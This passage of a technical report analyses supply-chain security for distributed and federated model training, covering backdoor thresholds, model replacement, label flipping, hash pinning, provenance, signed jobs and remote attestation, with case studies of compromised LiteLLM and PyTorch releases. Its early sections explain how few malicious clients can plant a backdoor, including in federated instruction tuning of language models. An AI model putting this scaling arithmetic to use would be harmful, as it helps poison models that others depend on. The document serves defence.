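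Andreina and colleagues trained nodes with different architectures and optimisers, which improved accuracy by up to about 40% against images designed to fool a similar model. Varying the models this way helps protect them after training, but a tampered package could still affect every node that loaded it.

### How many clients a backdoor needs

The calculations for majority control matter only if an attack needs a majority, and a backdoor may need far less. Under plain averaging, the attacker can make up for having few clients by sending larger updates. If the attacker's clients carry a share $s$ of the total weight and want to move the model from $w_t$ to $w^*$, each can send

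$$\Delta = \frac{w^* - w_t}{s}$$

If the honest updates are close to zero, as they may be late in training, the average moves the model almost exactly to $w^*$. An attacker with 20 of 100 clients multiplies the desired change by five, and an attacker with one client multiplies it by 100. This technique is called model replacement, and *CARVY-FL* (2026) treats its combination with a backdoor as the main threat. The large updates may reveal the attacker, so the share of clients the attacker controls matters more if the server limits the size of updates.

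The attacker may also be able to exaggerate $s$. Federated averaging gives more weight to clients with more examples, and Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, point out that a malicious client can inflate its count by copying its data. If a tampered library on 20 clients reported four times as many examples as they had, those clients would carry half the total weight.

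Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how many honest clients hold data that contradicts it. Fung and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits using ten honest clients, each of which held examples of a single digit. They then added malicious clients that labelled every 1 as a 7. With one malicious client, the model read 36% of the 1s as 7s, and with two it read 96% as 7s. Two attackers were enough because only one of the ten honest clients had any genuine 1s. This test changed labels rather than planting a backdoor, but honest clients might counteract a backdoor even less if its trigger never appears in their data.

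Recent measurements vary considerably, partly because the attacks differ. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) examined language models that learn to follow instructions from data held by many clients. Attackers poisoned 10% of the examples on some clients. The backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when 10% of clients were affected, and more than 60% of the time when 40% were.

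Attackers who control the client's training code can do better, and a tampered library would give them that control. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that 5% malicious clients planted a highly accurate backdoor in an image classifier with no visible loss of normal accuracy. It also tested an attack by one client out of 200 that took part only every tenth round. *DOPA* (2025) reports that an attack from a single client is feasible, even if that client takes part only occasionally. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, assumes that the attacker controls 10% of clients, half the share that one bad release would provide in the example with five libraries.

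Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that even these shares are unrealistically high. For example, 25% of the users of Google's Gboard keyboard would be 250 million phones. They estimate that attackers who break into phones and write the updates directly could control at most about 0.01% of clients. Such attackers would have to acquire or infect the phones, avoid detection, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. The researchers' experiments measured general loss of accuracy, not backdoors. When 1% of clients were malicious, simple defences mostly kept the loss below one percentage point.

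Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimates are convincing for attackers who take over phones one at a time, but a tampered library would remove much of the cost. The app's own update would install the malicious code, and code poisoning can adjust itself during training without an engineer. They consider an insider at the app's developer who reaches more than 10% of clients, but set the case aside because that person would probably also control the server. Someone who compromises a library in the app could reach as many phones without controlling the server.

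They also consider such attacks unlikely in federations of banks or hospitals, because contracts bind the members, and professionals maintain their software. Professional maintenance reduces the risk from old vulnerabilities, but it often involves installing new releases promptly, and a new release can be malicious.

In the example, using five libraries can make a backdoor more or less likely, depending on how many clients the attacker needs. If 20 clients are enough, going from one library to five raises the annual risk from 2% to 9.6%. If the attacker needs 40, the same change lowers it to 0.38%. The instruction-tuning experiments suggest that some attacks need between 10% and 40% of clients, so five libraries could either raise or lower the risk. Ten libraries would lower the risk in both cases, but individual clients would be compromised more frequently.

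### Matching the arrangement to the attack

A well-guarded shared library protects better against attacks that need only one compromised machine. Credential theft is the clearest example, because a stolen cloud key works as well whether it came from one machine or a hundred. A stolen client credential can also let an attacker exploit a flaw in the server's deserialiser. Outvoting a compromised machine does not recover what it has leaked. Castro and Liskov state that their method has this limit. Each server needs to read the data to do its work, so a single faulty one can reveal it.

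In a cluster that combines gradients by plain averaging, one worker that knows the other gradients can set the average to anything. Dividing such a cluster among five libraries would give attackers five chances to compromise the one worker they need. A cluster under one operator therefore has good reason to use a single library, unless it also changes how it combines gradients.

Diversity helps most when a robust aggregation rule prevents a minority of clients from controlling the model. The attacker then has to compromise several libraries, and the server still has honest updates to compare with the bad ones. The defence proposed by Fung and colleagues, for example, requires at least one honest client with data for each class the model has to recognise.

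A federation could try to get both benefits by sharing one closely guarded program for messages and credentials while letting members choose different training libraries. The training library would have to run in a separate process, under an account that cannot read the credentials. Packages in the same Python program can read and alter one another, so a malicious training library could otherwise take the credentials from memory. Even with this separation, a tampered library could hide a client's private data in that client's local update.

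An operator can also use a second library as a check without installing it on every machine. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written control programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Two programs cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote, but they don't need to if the system can safely stop, and a training run can usually pause. A cluster operator could recompute occasional batches with a different library on an isolated machine and pause the run if the results differed by more than rounding error. This check would miss tampering in a package that both libraries use.

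## Building and distributing one approved version

An operator who controls every worker can decide exactly which files each one loads. Operators usually vet one set of library versions, pack it into a container image called the approved build, and start every worker from that image. The process begins with a list of packages and ends with a check on each machine that tries to join a run.

### Listing every dependency

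The operator first installs the training software on an empty machine and records each installed package, its version and the package that required it. The list doesn't block any package by itself, but the operator needs it to know which packages' versions to control. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), LiteLLM's account of the March attack, warns that teams could have received the malicious release through an agent framework that depended on LiteLLM.

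Having fewer dependencies gives attackers fewer ways in. In May 2026 someone published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package. LiteLLM was unaffected, according to its *Security Update* (2026), because it calls Mistral's service directly over HTTP and never installs the package. Maintainers of large projects don't always want to remove dependencies, though. Gao and colleagues describe two proposals to remove optional dependencies from PyTorch, made explicitly to reduce supply-chain risk. The maintainers rejected both because they saw too little value in the change.

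A list of Python packages also leaves out graphics drivers, system libraries, compiled code bundled inside other packages, and the tools that run during the build. One such tool was the scanner Trivy. LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest version of it without verifying a checksum, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*.

### Fixing versions and hashes

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. The operator records the exact version and hash of every package in a lock file. In hash-checking mode, pip then rejects any file whose hash doesn't match the lock file. It also rejects any dependency without a listed hash, so installation fails if the operator has left out a transitive dependency.

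LangWatch's *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability* (2026) credits lock files with keeping the March release out of the company's products. LiteLLM's official Docker images were also unaffected. Dholakia and Jaffer say this is because the images had pinned dependencies and did not use the affected PyPI packages, so pinning may be only part of the reason.

Pinning a version number without a hash is weaker, because a PyPI release is a collection of files, usually a source archive and several wheels (prebuilt packages for particular operating systems and Python versions). Until July 2026, someone with a stolen token could add a wheel to a years-old release. Since pip normally installs a suitable wheel rather than a source archive, a team that had used the same version for years could have received malicious code.

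PyPI announced on 22 July that it no longer accepts new files for a release after 14 days (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). It knew of no attack that had added files to an old release, and thought attackers hadn't noticed that they could. Some projects relied on adding files late, mostly to support new versions of Python. *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a discussion on Python's forum, counted 1,295 projects that had added files 14 or more days after a release in roughly a year. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added a wheel for Python 3.14 that late. PyPI tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because they have no official way to check whether a release is closed. A hash protects them with or without the rule, including during the first 14 days.

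The same caution applies to tags, the readable labels on container images and build components, because their owner can point them at something else. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how attackers did this to Trivy's tags in March. In October, the tags "latest" and "main-stable" on LiteLLM's Docker images pointed to a malicious image for about two and a half hours, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). An operator should therefore request images by digest, a hash of their contents.

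A matching hash shows that a file is the one the operator chose, but not that the file is harmless. After the March attack, LiteLLM audited its older releases and advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier. Version 1.82.6 was free of the malware, but it had a flaw that let attackers insert database commands into a request, which LiteLLM says affects every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Teams that pinned 1.82.6 and never updated it kept that flaw, so someone has to be responsible for updating the lock file.

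### Installing from a private mirror

A private mirror is the operator's own package index, which holds only approved files. Build machines install from it and cannot reach PyPI. This would have stopped the fake torchtriton package, which pip fetched from PyPI. A mirror also keeps builds working when a project deletes an old release.

Someone has to review requests for new packages, and slow reviews tempt researchers to bypass the process. Many mirrors can instead fetch missing packages from PyPI automatically. This saves work but removes most of the protection, because the mirror will also fetch malicious releases. It may then keep serving its stored copy of a malicious release after PyPI has removed the original.

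### Waiting before accepting new releases

A waiting period works if someone else discovers the malware before the wait ends. Credential stealers have usually been discovered within a few hours. The October version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for less than two hours. Dholakia and Jaffer say PyPI quarantined the March versions after about 40 minutes, but PyPI's incident report gives about two and a half hours. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies spotted the October release within six minutes. Even so, The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites an estimate of about 49,000 downloads before PyPI quarantined the October release.

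Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days by default before proposing a new release. GitHub's reasoning, quoted in Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* (2026), is that three days outlasts most of these attacks without delaying updates longer than necessary. But the fake torchtriton stayed on PyPI for five days, so an operator with a three-day wait could still have installed it from 28 December, while a one-week wait would have prevented this.

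A fixed waiting period before adopting a new release protects against malware only if someone notices the malware in that time. A library that slightly altered gradients could go undetected for seven days, or even seventy.

Waiting also delays security fixes, which can be dangerous because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that AI agents let attackers turn a patch into an attack before users have upgraded. LiteLLM plans to send fixes for its most severe flaws to organisations privately before publishing them. GitHub avoids the delay by exempting security updates from the three-day wait.

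An operator needs a similar exception but must be careful about who can invoke it, because an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. A reasonable rule is to skip the wait only after reading the changed code and finding a published advisory from a source other than the package's release notes. How often to use the exception depends on the machine. A federation's server, which accepts outside connections, needs fixes sooner than a worker on a closed network.

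### Building the image

The build machine should start empty, install only from the mirror and be deleted when the build is finished. It should hold no publishing credentials, since a separate job can publish the build without running any of the libraries. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* attributes the March attack to a compromised package in its pipeline that could read secrets it didn't need. Changing the pipeline takes considerable work. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* release notes say the company stopped all releases for a week while it rebuilt its pipeline and investigators reviewed the attack.

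Isolation limits what a malicious build tool can steal, but the tool can still alter the image it is building. A reproducible build, in which the same source and tools always produce the same bytes, can reveal the change. Two administrators can build the image on separate machines and compare hashes, which will differ if an attacker has altered the image on one machine.

Exact reproduction is fiddly because compilers and packaging tools insert timestamps, and files may go into an archive in a different order each time. Some parts of a training image cannot be rebuilt from source because Nvidia distributes libraries such as cuDNN only in compiled form. The method also fails if both machines use the same tampered compiler, since they will produce identical tampered images.

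When a full rebuild is impractical, an operator can compare each published package with its public source code. LiteLLM did this after March for 20 PyPI releases and 20 Docker images and reported that all matched.

### Provenance, Trusted Publishing and SLSA

Comparing packages with source code takes a lot of work, so some projects publish provenance, a signed record of which source and build process produced a package. The mirror can check this record before accepting the package.

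PyPI's Trusted Publishing provides the identity behind such a record. A project's owner registers a repository and release workflow with PyPI. When the workflow runs, the build service issues it a signed identity token that identifies both. If these match the registration, PyPI returns an upload token that expires within minutes. The workflow can also create an attestation, a signed statement that links a file's hash to the workflow that published it. PyPI publishes the attestation alongside the file, but it protects only users whose tools check it.

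SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification that grades builds by how hard it would be to falsify their provenance.

| SLSA build level | What it requires | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces a provenance record | Write a false record |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the record | Tamper with the service from inside a build |
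| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Have the service build malicious source and record it accurately |

After the March attack, LiteLLM said it planned to add SLSA provenance so that users could verify where a release came from. The October attack showed that a valid signature is weak evidence of a release's safety once an attacker controls the publisher's accounts. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the attacker used an owner's token to switch off branch protection and replace the release workflow. The new workflow took its code from the repository Berri-AI/litellm instead of the genuine BerriAI/litellm. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published a release from that code.

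Mozilla.ai, which also uses Trusted Publishing, had claimed in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) that it prevents a compromised developer account from publishing a malicious package. October's attack is a counterexample. Trusted Publishing stops an attacker who has only a stolen PyPI token, but not one who can edit the trusted workflow.

Checking provenance could still have helped. Help Net Security notes that the container image's build records listed the lookalike repository as the source. A program that compared this name with the expected one would have rejected the image, though a person might well have missed the extra hyphen. If the attacker had put the malware in the genuine repository, the records would have looked normal.

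### Signing the finished image

After testing the image, the operator signs its digest, and each machine checks the signature before starting it. An attacker with write access to the image store then can't simply swap the image. The signing key should be on a different machine from the one that builds the image, ideally in hardware that signs without revealing the key.

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key after the October attack and in November switched to keyless signing, in which a signing service gives the build a short-lived certificate tied to the build's identity. This leaves no stored key to steal, but it would not have prevented the October attack, because the service would also have certified the hijacked workflow.

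### Starting the workers

Training containers often install missing packages as they start. If workers restart on different days, they can get different versions, none of which the operator has vetted. To prevent this, the operator makes the image's files read-only and blocks access to package indexes. People resent this rule mainly because a researcher who wants one extra package has to wait for a new image.

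Code from outside the approved image can still run. Gao and colleagues say that programs often have `trust_remote_code` permanently switched on. This Hugging Face setting runs code supplied with a downloaded model. Python can also load packages from a shared home directory alongside those in the image.

#### A few workers first

A new image should go to a few workers before the rest. These workers should do a separate test run, with credentials that work only for that run, because under plain averaging a single tampered worker can control the result of the real training run. The operator runs the old and new images with the same starting parameters and batches, then compares the gradients and the trained models. Small differences are normal after an update because the new image may use routines that round differently, so the operator has to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable.

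Test runs may miss malicious code that acts only occasionally. If a library tampers with 1% of runs at random, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 18% for 20 runs and reaches 95% only after about 300. The code could also wait for a large job. PyTorch's launcher gives every process the total number of processes, so a library could stay inactive in a test with four processes and activate when there are four hundred.

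#### Checking what each worker runs

Before a worker joins the real run, it reports the digest of its image and the coordinator compares it with the approved one. The check takes almost no time and catches machines that missed an update or started from an old copy. The worker should also report its graphics driver, which the digest doesn't cover because the driver is normally installed on the host machine rather than in the image.

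An intruder who controls a worker can defeat the check by reporting the approved digest whatever the machine is running, unless remote attestation backs the report with evidence from the hardware. Even an accurate report describes only the files the worker started from, and Python packages can change one another in memory afterwards.

### Which safeguards would have helped

The entries in the next table are inferences from how the attacks worked, assuming an operator already had each safeguard in place when the attack began.

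| Attack | Hashes of earlier versions | Three-day wait | Comparison with official source | Provenance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Yes | Only until 28 December | Yes | Yes, if the real package had provenance |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Yes | Probably | Yes | Only for the last two versions |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if earlier releases had provenance |
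| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, if earlier releases had provenance |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it checked the exact repository name |

The hash column slightly overstates how much protection hashes give. An operator who updated the lock file during an attack would have recorded the malicious file's hash and installed that file everywhere, so hashes work best combined with a delay before adopting new releases. In the Ultralytics attack, the first two malicious versions came through the project's release process and could have carried valid provenance, while the attacker published the last two with a stolen token.

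Testing on a few workers would have given less protection against these attacks. Most of the malware stole credentials, so it could succeed on the first machine that ran it, though a test machine with worthless credentials would have limited the loss. Checking digests would not have caught a malicious package already in the approved image, because every worker's digest would have matched.

The safeguards that machine-learning projects discuss most are not always the strongest. Gao and colleagues used language models to search 549,635 issues and proposed changes from 50 popular projects on GitHub. They counted a project as discussing a safeguard if at least ten of its issues or proposed changes were relevant to that safeguard.

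| Safeguard | Projects that discussed it, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Version pinning | 21 |
| Detecting misspelled package names | 19 |
| Rules for choosing between dependencies | 18 |
| Removing unused dependencies | 14 |
| Reproducible builds | 11 |
| A dedicated build service | 8 |
| Code isolation and sandboxing | 6 |
| A vetting process | 2 |

The researchers read the discussions and found that security was usually not the main reason for using even the popular safeguards. Most people wanted pinning so that their results would stay the same, and fewer dependencies so that their code would be tidier. The survey measured what contributors discussed in public, so a project could use a safeguard without appearing in the count. Discussing security did not guarantee safety either. Attackers published malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning in 2026, even though it ranked eighth of the 50 for its share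 of security discussions, at 4.3% compared with 1.4% for PyTorch.

### The build server as a target

Once every worker accepts only the approved image, the machines and accounts that produce it become the most valuable target in the system. An attacker who controls them can run code on every worker by putting it in an image that has a correct hash and a valid signature.

LiteLLM had tried to protect its equivalent by letting only one account, tied to a laptop in its office, approve releases. According to IT-Administrator, the company relaxed this rule in the week of the October attack so that two engineers could send customers bug fixes every day. The attacker had stolen tokens from both engineers and an owner, which was enough to start the release, approve it and delete the workflow's records. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces all three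 thefts to the master key, which LiteLLM had exposed in a public repository in May.

An operator can require two people to approve each release with physical security keys, so that a copied token isn't enough. Any exception to this rule for urgent work should expire automatically. Build logs should go straight to storage that no release account can delete from. A second administrator can rebuild the image on a machine that the release accounts can't reach, and withhold the signature if the hashes differ.

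## Securing federations whose members choose their own software

A cluster operator can refuse to start a worker that lacks the approved image, but the coordinator of a hospital federation usually can't, because each hospital owns its machines and has its own IT department and purchasing rules. The server therefore receives numbers from programs that the coordinator did not install and cannot inspect.

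### What the coordinator loses and gains

Ten hospitals that choose their own software may have ten different dependency trees, so a malicious package can be several layers deep in one hospital's tree and absent from another's.

Hospitals also update at different speeds. Suppose six of them use the same framework and install new releases after 0, 0, 3, 7, 14 and 60 days. When the framework's developers fix a vulnerability, half of these hospitals have the fix within three days, but attackers who study the fix can still find a vulnerable hospital for 60 days. Updating quickly increases the risk from malicious releases, however. A malicious release that stays online for two days reaches only the two hospitals that update immediately.

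When an attack needs only one member, its difficulty depends on the least careful member. In a federation of ten hospitals, an attacker who steals one hospital's credential can connect to the server as that hospital. If the message format is unsafe, the attacker may then be able to take over the server, however careful the other nine hospitals are.

The server also can't easily distinguish tampering from unusual data. A cancer hospital's updates, for example, would push the model towards diagnosing cancer more often. A compromised library that changed some "healthy" labels to "cancer" at an ordinary hospital would push the model the same way, and the server couldn't check the labels because it never sees the scans. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a filter for unusual updates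 may discard honest ones from members with unusual data or accept well-disguised malicious ones. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues add that attackers can deliberately exploit the differences between members' data.

Members that use different software can return different results without any tampering. For example, many image models use batch normalisation, which rescales values using running averages of their mean and spread. By default, PyTorch gives each new batch ten times as much weight in those averages as Keras, an interface to TensorFlow. Two hospitals with identical data could therefore return different averages.

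In exchange, a bad release reaches only its own software group, and the other hospitals' honest updates dilute the damage.

### Ten hospitals and two frameworks

Suppose ten hospitals hold equal amounts of data. Six train with framework A and four with framework B. Both frameworks use the same array library, a package that stores and processes grids of numbers. In one round, the correct update to one parameter is +1 at every hospital, but a tampered release reverses the sign, so the hospitals that run it send −1. The server takes either the mean of the ten values, as in federated averaging, or the median, a simple form of robust aggregation.

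The hospitals on framework A have the update delays given above, and the table covers the case where nobody removes the bad release once it is installed.

| Bad release | Hospitals sending −1 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, withdrawn after two days | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| A, unnoticed for ten days | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A, unnoticed for a month | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, unnoticed for more than 60 days | 6 | −0.2 | −1 |
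| B, installed by all its users | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Array library, installed everywhere | 10 | −1 | −1 |

While fewer than half the hospitals run the bad release of A, the median gives the right answer and the mean only slows training. Once all six run it, the median is worse than the mean because the four honest hospitals have no effect on it. A bad release of B can't reach a majority of hospitals, however long it goes unnoticed. With real data the honest values would vary, so even a minority of tampered updates could shift the median somewhat.

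The array library compromises every hospital, including those that chose B to avoid depending on A. All ten values agree, so the round looks healthier than one in which only the hospitals on A are compromised.

A malicious release of the array library might not reach everyone at first, because frameworks often accept only certain versions of their dependencies. If A needs an older series of the library than B does, a malicious release in the newer series reaches only the four hospitals on B. But an attacker with the library's publishing token could upload a malicious release in each series.

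If the release of A steals credentials instead of reversing updates, the attacker has two hospitals' keys on the first day, however the server combines the updates.

### Version conflicts

The coordinator could ask everyone to install the same versions, but this often fails for ordinary technical reasons. *Understanding Developer Pain Points in Federated Learning* (Saed, Alam and Roy, 2026) analysed 495 questions on Stack Overflow and 9,116 issues and proposed changes from 92 GitHub projects. Of the Stack Overflow questions, 48 concerned installing TensorFlow Federated and 21 concerned setting up PySyft, another federated framework, together making up 14% of the total. The PySyft questions also had the most views, averaging about 1,860 each.

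A common cause was that a framework worked only with a narrow range of Python, TensorFlow or PyTorch versions, which conflicted with software already on the machine. One developer wanted to run the framework FedML on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer, which required matching versions of Nvidia's system software, PyTorch and NumPy (a widely used array library). Changing one could force changes to the others. A hospital in this position may keep an old, vulnerable version because the patched version would break its training software.

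An earlier study, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bugs in Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2023), found far fewer of these problems. It classified 1,119 bugs from 17 frameworks and traced only 19 (1.7%) to incompatible dependencies. It also classified the bugs by symptom and found 17 that made installation fail. But the study counted bugs in the frameworks, nearly two-thirds of them from FATE, and a framework that clashes with a hospital's existing software may have no bug to fix. The newer study is therefore better evidence of what members experience, although people who install a framework without trouble rarely post about it.

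### A required container or a small common client

A coordinator can limit the variety of software in several ways, each of which leaves something that all members share.

| Arrangement | What members still choose | What could still compromise all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Required container | Hardware and host system | The container image |
| Small common client | Training framework and its dependencies | The client, or a package used by every framework |
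| Signed jobs with local approval | Whether to run each job, and with which libraries | A malicious job that every data owner approves |
| Restricted training plans | Possibly the framework that carries out the plan | A harmful plan, or the program that interprets plans |
| Software inventory | Anything the joining rules allow | Any package on every member's list |

Requiring a container gives the coordinator most of the benefits of an approved build, but a bad image would reach all ten hospitals, compared with six for a bad release of A.

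Containers also cause compatibility problems. Saed and colleagues describe images whose version tags had disappeared, and machines with ARM processors that downloaded images built for a different processor type. In one project, the configuration file for starting the containers no longer worked with the current images, so even people who followed the official instructions failed. The coordinator has to test every image on the members' hardware and keep old images available until every member has switched to the new ones. Members may also object to running an image they can't inspect. Publishing its source and build instructions lets a hospital rebuild the image and compare hashes before accepting it.

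Alternatively, the federation can require only a small client that handles messages and credentials, and let each hospital run the training software of its choice in a separate process. The client writes the model's tensors to a folder in a tensor-only format. The training process, which has no network access, reads them and writes back an update. The client checks that the update's tensors have the expected names and shapes before sending it.

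A small client has less code to vet and fewer dependencies. Shao and colleagues found that 736 of the 1,119 bugs they studied (66%) were in auxiliary parts of the frameworks, such as utilities and examples. Leaving out those parts should remove many faults, though few of the bugs in the study were security flaws. Checking shapes does not stop a tampered framework from writing harmful numbers of the right shape.

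Each hospital also needs an adapter, code that connects its own data and framework to the common client. *FedReady* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write this code for each site. The agents can propose code but can't approve it, contact another site or change the list of participants. The paper acknowledges that these restrictions organise the workflow but do not provide strong isolation. NVIDIA FLARE tests the jobs on synthetic data before training begins. These tests can show that an adapter works, but they could miss malicious code that activates only on real patients' records.

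### Code sent by the server

A server that sends members code to run can become a single point of failure, whatever software they choose. If the coordinator writes separate versions of the training script for frameworks A and B, an attacker who controls the server can change both and reach all ten hospitals in the next round without compromising either framework.

In the image-stealing attack by Gong and colleagues, the server supplied the training code. The attack needed only a few extra lines in that code and no tampering with any public package.

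Signed jobs reduce this risk because the server that delivers the code cannot approve it. The coordinator packs the training script, its settings and the permitted library versions into a job, then signs the job's hash with a key kept on another machine. At each hospital, the data owner reviews the job and adds a second signature. The hospital's client runs the job only if both signatures are valid. An expiry date and a job number in the signed package prevent an attacker from reusing an old, flawed job.

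Reviewers can concentrate on what has changed since the last approved job. They might well notice an extra loss function or code that saves images in the parameters, but they won't see those lines if they are in a tampered library that the job calls.

The owners also cannot sign the model's parameters in advance, because these change every round, so a hospital that approves every job still needs to check the parameters it receives. Gong and colleagues list five earlier attacks that rely on unusual parameters without changing the model's structure, the most successful of which recovered 64 of 128 images. They rate all five as easy to detect and report that none worked with federated averaging, so changing the code gives an attacker much more than changing the parameters.

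Manual approval also takes time. Ten hospitals might be able to review a new job each month, but they could not keep up with a research team that changes its code every day.

### Restricted plans on Google's phones

Google faced this problem on a much larger scale in its first production system for federated learning. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner et al., 2019) reports that about 10 million phones took part each day and that engineers could start or stop several experiments daily. Google could not ask phone owners to review code, so it restricted what the server could send and automated most of the checks.

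Engineers wrote training tasks in Python, but the phones never ran that code. Google's tools turned each task into a plan with separate parts for the phone and the server. The phone's part contained a TensorFlow graph, which describes the mathematical operations to perform. It also specified which stored examples to use, how to group them into batches and how many times to go through them.

The server accepted a plan for release only if it met four conditions:

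1. The code that generated it was auditable and had passed peer review.
2. The engineer had supplied tests, and the plan passed them in simulation.
3. The plan's use of memory and other resources stayed within a safe range for the phones.
4. The tests passed on every version of TensorFlow that the plan claimed to support, running in an emulated Android phone.

The last condition mattered because some phones had TensorFlow versions that were many months old. Google's tools rewrote the graph for the older versions and retested it. An incompatible change that needed such a rewrite came about once every three months, and one that needed a more complicated workaround came slightly less often. A hospital federation could use similar plans with both A and B, but it would have to maintain a translator for each framework and test every supported version.

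A plan gives an attacker fewer options than a Python script, which can read any file available to the program that runs it. This restriction works only if the program that interprets plans blocks unnecessary operations, since TensorFlow includes some that read and write files. A plan can also corrupt a model using only permitted arithmetic, such as a hidden loss that trains a backdoor, so Google's peer review had to catch such plans.

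### Software inventories as a condition of joining

A federation that lets its members choose their own software can still require them to report what they run. Each time a hospital's client starts, it can list the installed packages with their versions and hashes, including transitive dependencies and the graphics driver. In the ten-hospital example, the coordinator could see from these lists that A and B share an array library, which would not be clear from the framework names alone.

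The federation can set minimum standards. It might refuse known malicious versions immediately and give members a week to install a fix for a serious vulnerability. This raises the security of the least careful member without requiring everyone to use the same framework. The federation also needs a rule for a hospital whose framework doesn't yet work with the fixed package, perhaps suspending it from training until it can update.

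Google collected something similar from its phones. Bonawitz and colleagues say the system logged the phone model, operating system and version of the federated software. It combined the records without personally identifying information and alerted engineers to unusual changes. Such combined records can show, for example, that 5% of phones still run an old version, but not which phones.

Inventories can help attackers too, because a central list of vulnerable versions would show them which hospital to attack first. Hospitals can instead keep their lists locally. When a bad release is discovered, the coordinator sends out its hash and each hospital reports whether it has that file. Either way, the coordinator relies on reports from each hospital's machine, and malware on that machine could omit itself from them.

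### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation provides stronger evidence of what software a machine has loaded. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the host operating system can't normally read or alter what is inside. Some TEEs hold a single program, and others hold a virtual machine with its own operating system.

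Suppose a federation's server wants to check a hospital's client before sending it the model. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The hospital starts the client in a TEE, and the processor computes hashes of the software as it loads. *Private Computation Space* (2026), which describes a federated system for agriculture, lists the virtual machine, kernel, boot configuration and deployed program as the parts to measure. The kernel is the core of the operating system.
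2. The server sends a new random number, called a nonce.
3. The TEE returns the hashes and the nonce in a report, signed with a key that the processor protects.
4. The server checks that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer and that the nonce is the one it just sent. The nonce stops an attacker from reusing an old report.
5. The server compares the hashes with reference values for approved software. If they match, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE and sends the model.

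The server could accept two sets of reference values, one for an approved build of A and one for an approved build of B. Members would still have a choice, and the coordinator would have good evidence of which software group each hospital belonged to. But every update to either framework would require new reference values, so members couldn't upgrade on their own schedule.

### Attested training for Gboard

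Google now uses attestation in the opposite direction, to show phones what its servers will run. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new production system for training Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. Phones used to train on their own data and send updates. Now they upload encrypted training data, and servers train on it inside TEEs. The paper therefore defines federated learning by the control that clients keep over their data, not by where the computation happens.

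Before a phone uploads anything, it has to establish which program will be able to read its data:

1. Google writes an access policy that contains the training program, in Python, and the hashes of the software that may run it. It publishes the policy in a transparency log, a public record that outsiders can inspect.
2. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in TEEs. It checks that the log contains both the key service's software and the access policy.
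3. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
4. When training begins, the key service compares the main server's firmware, kernel, operating system and container with the policy. It releases the decryption key only if they match.
5. The main server runs the Python program in the policy and refuses any other. It also checks the measurements of each helper server before giving it work.
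6. The program adds noise, so that the results reveal little about any one person, and releases the trained model.

The new system reached more phones. For a Japanese language model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, whereas the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and performed no worse on the main measures of typing performance. So far Google has trained only fairly small models this way, with up to 10 million parameters.

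With this design, a tampered phone app can still upload false examples, but it can no longer send arbitrary updates, because Google's servers compute them. The attacker can then only poison the data, which is probably a weaker attack.

But the training libraries now run on a small group of servers, as few as 14 machines in Google's experiments. A malicious library in the servers' approved software could affect every upload used in training. Google reduces this risk by publishing the source code and making the builds reproducible, so outsiders can confirm that a hash in the policy matches public code. They still have to read that code and its dependencies to find anything malicious.

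A run can also depend on inputs that are not in the published program. The operator can supply settings, or a private method for processing each person's data, while the program is running. Auditors can see how the program uses these inputs but not necessarily what they contain.

Some hospitals could not adopt this arrangement because their rules don't allow even encrypted patient records to leave the building. They would need to put the TEEs on their own premises.

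### Attesting the members' machines

Several research systems attest the software on clients. Daly and colleagues mention that Intel designed its OpenFL framework to run training in TEEs on members' machines, so that a TEE on the server could check which code had run before accepting an update. *ExclaveFL* (2024) uses NVIDIA FLARE and runs each step, such as training or aggregation, inside a protected virtual machine, producing a signed record of the step along with a measurement of the system.

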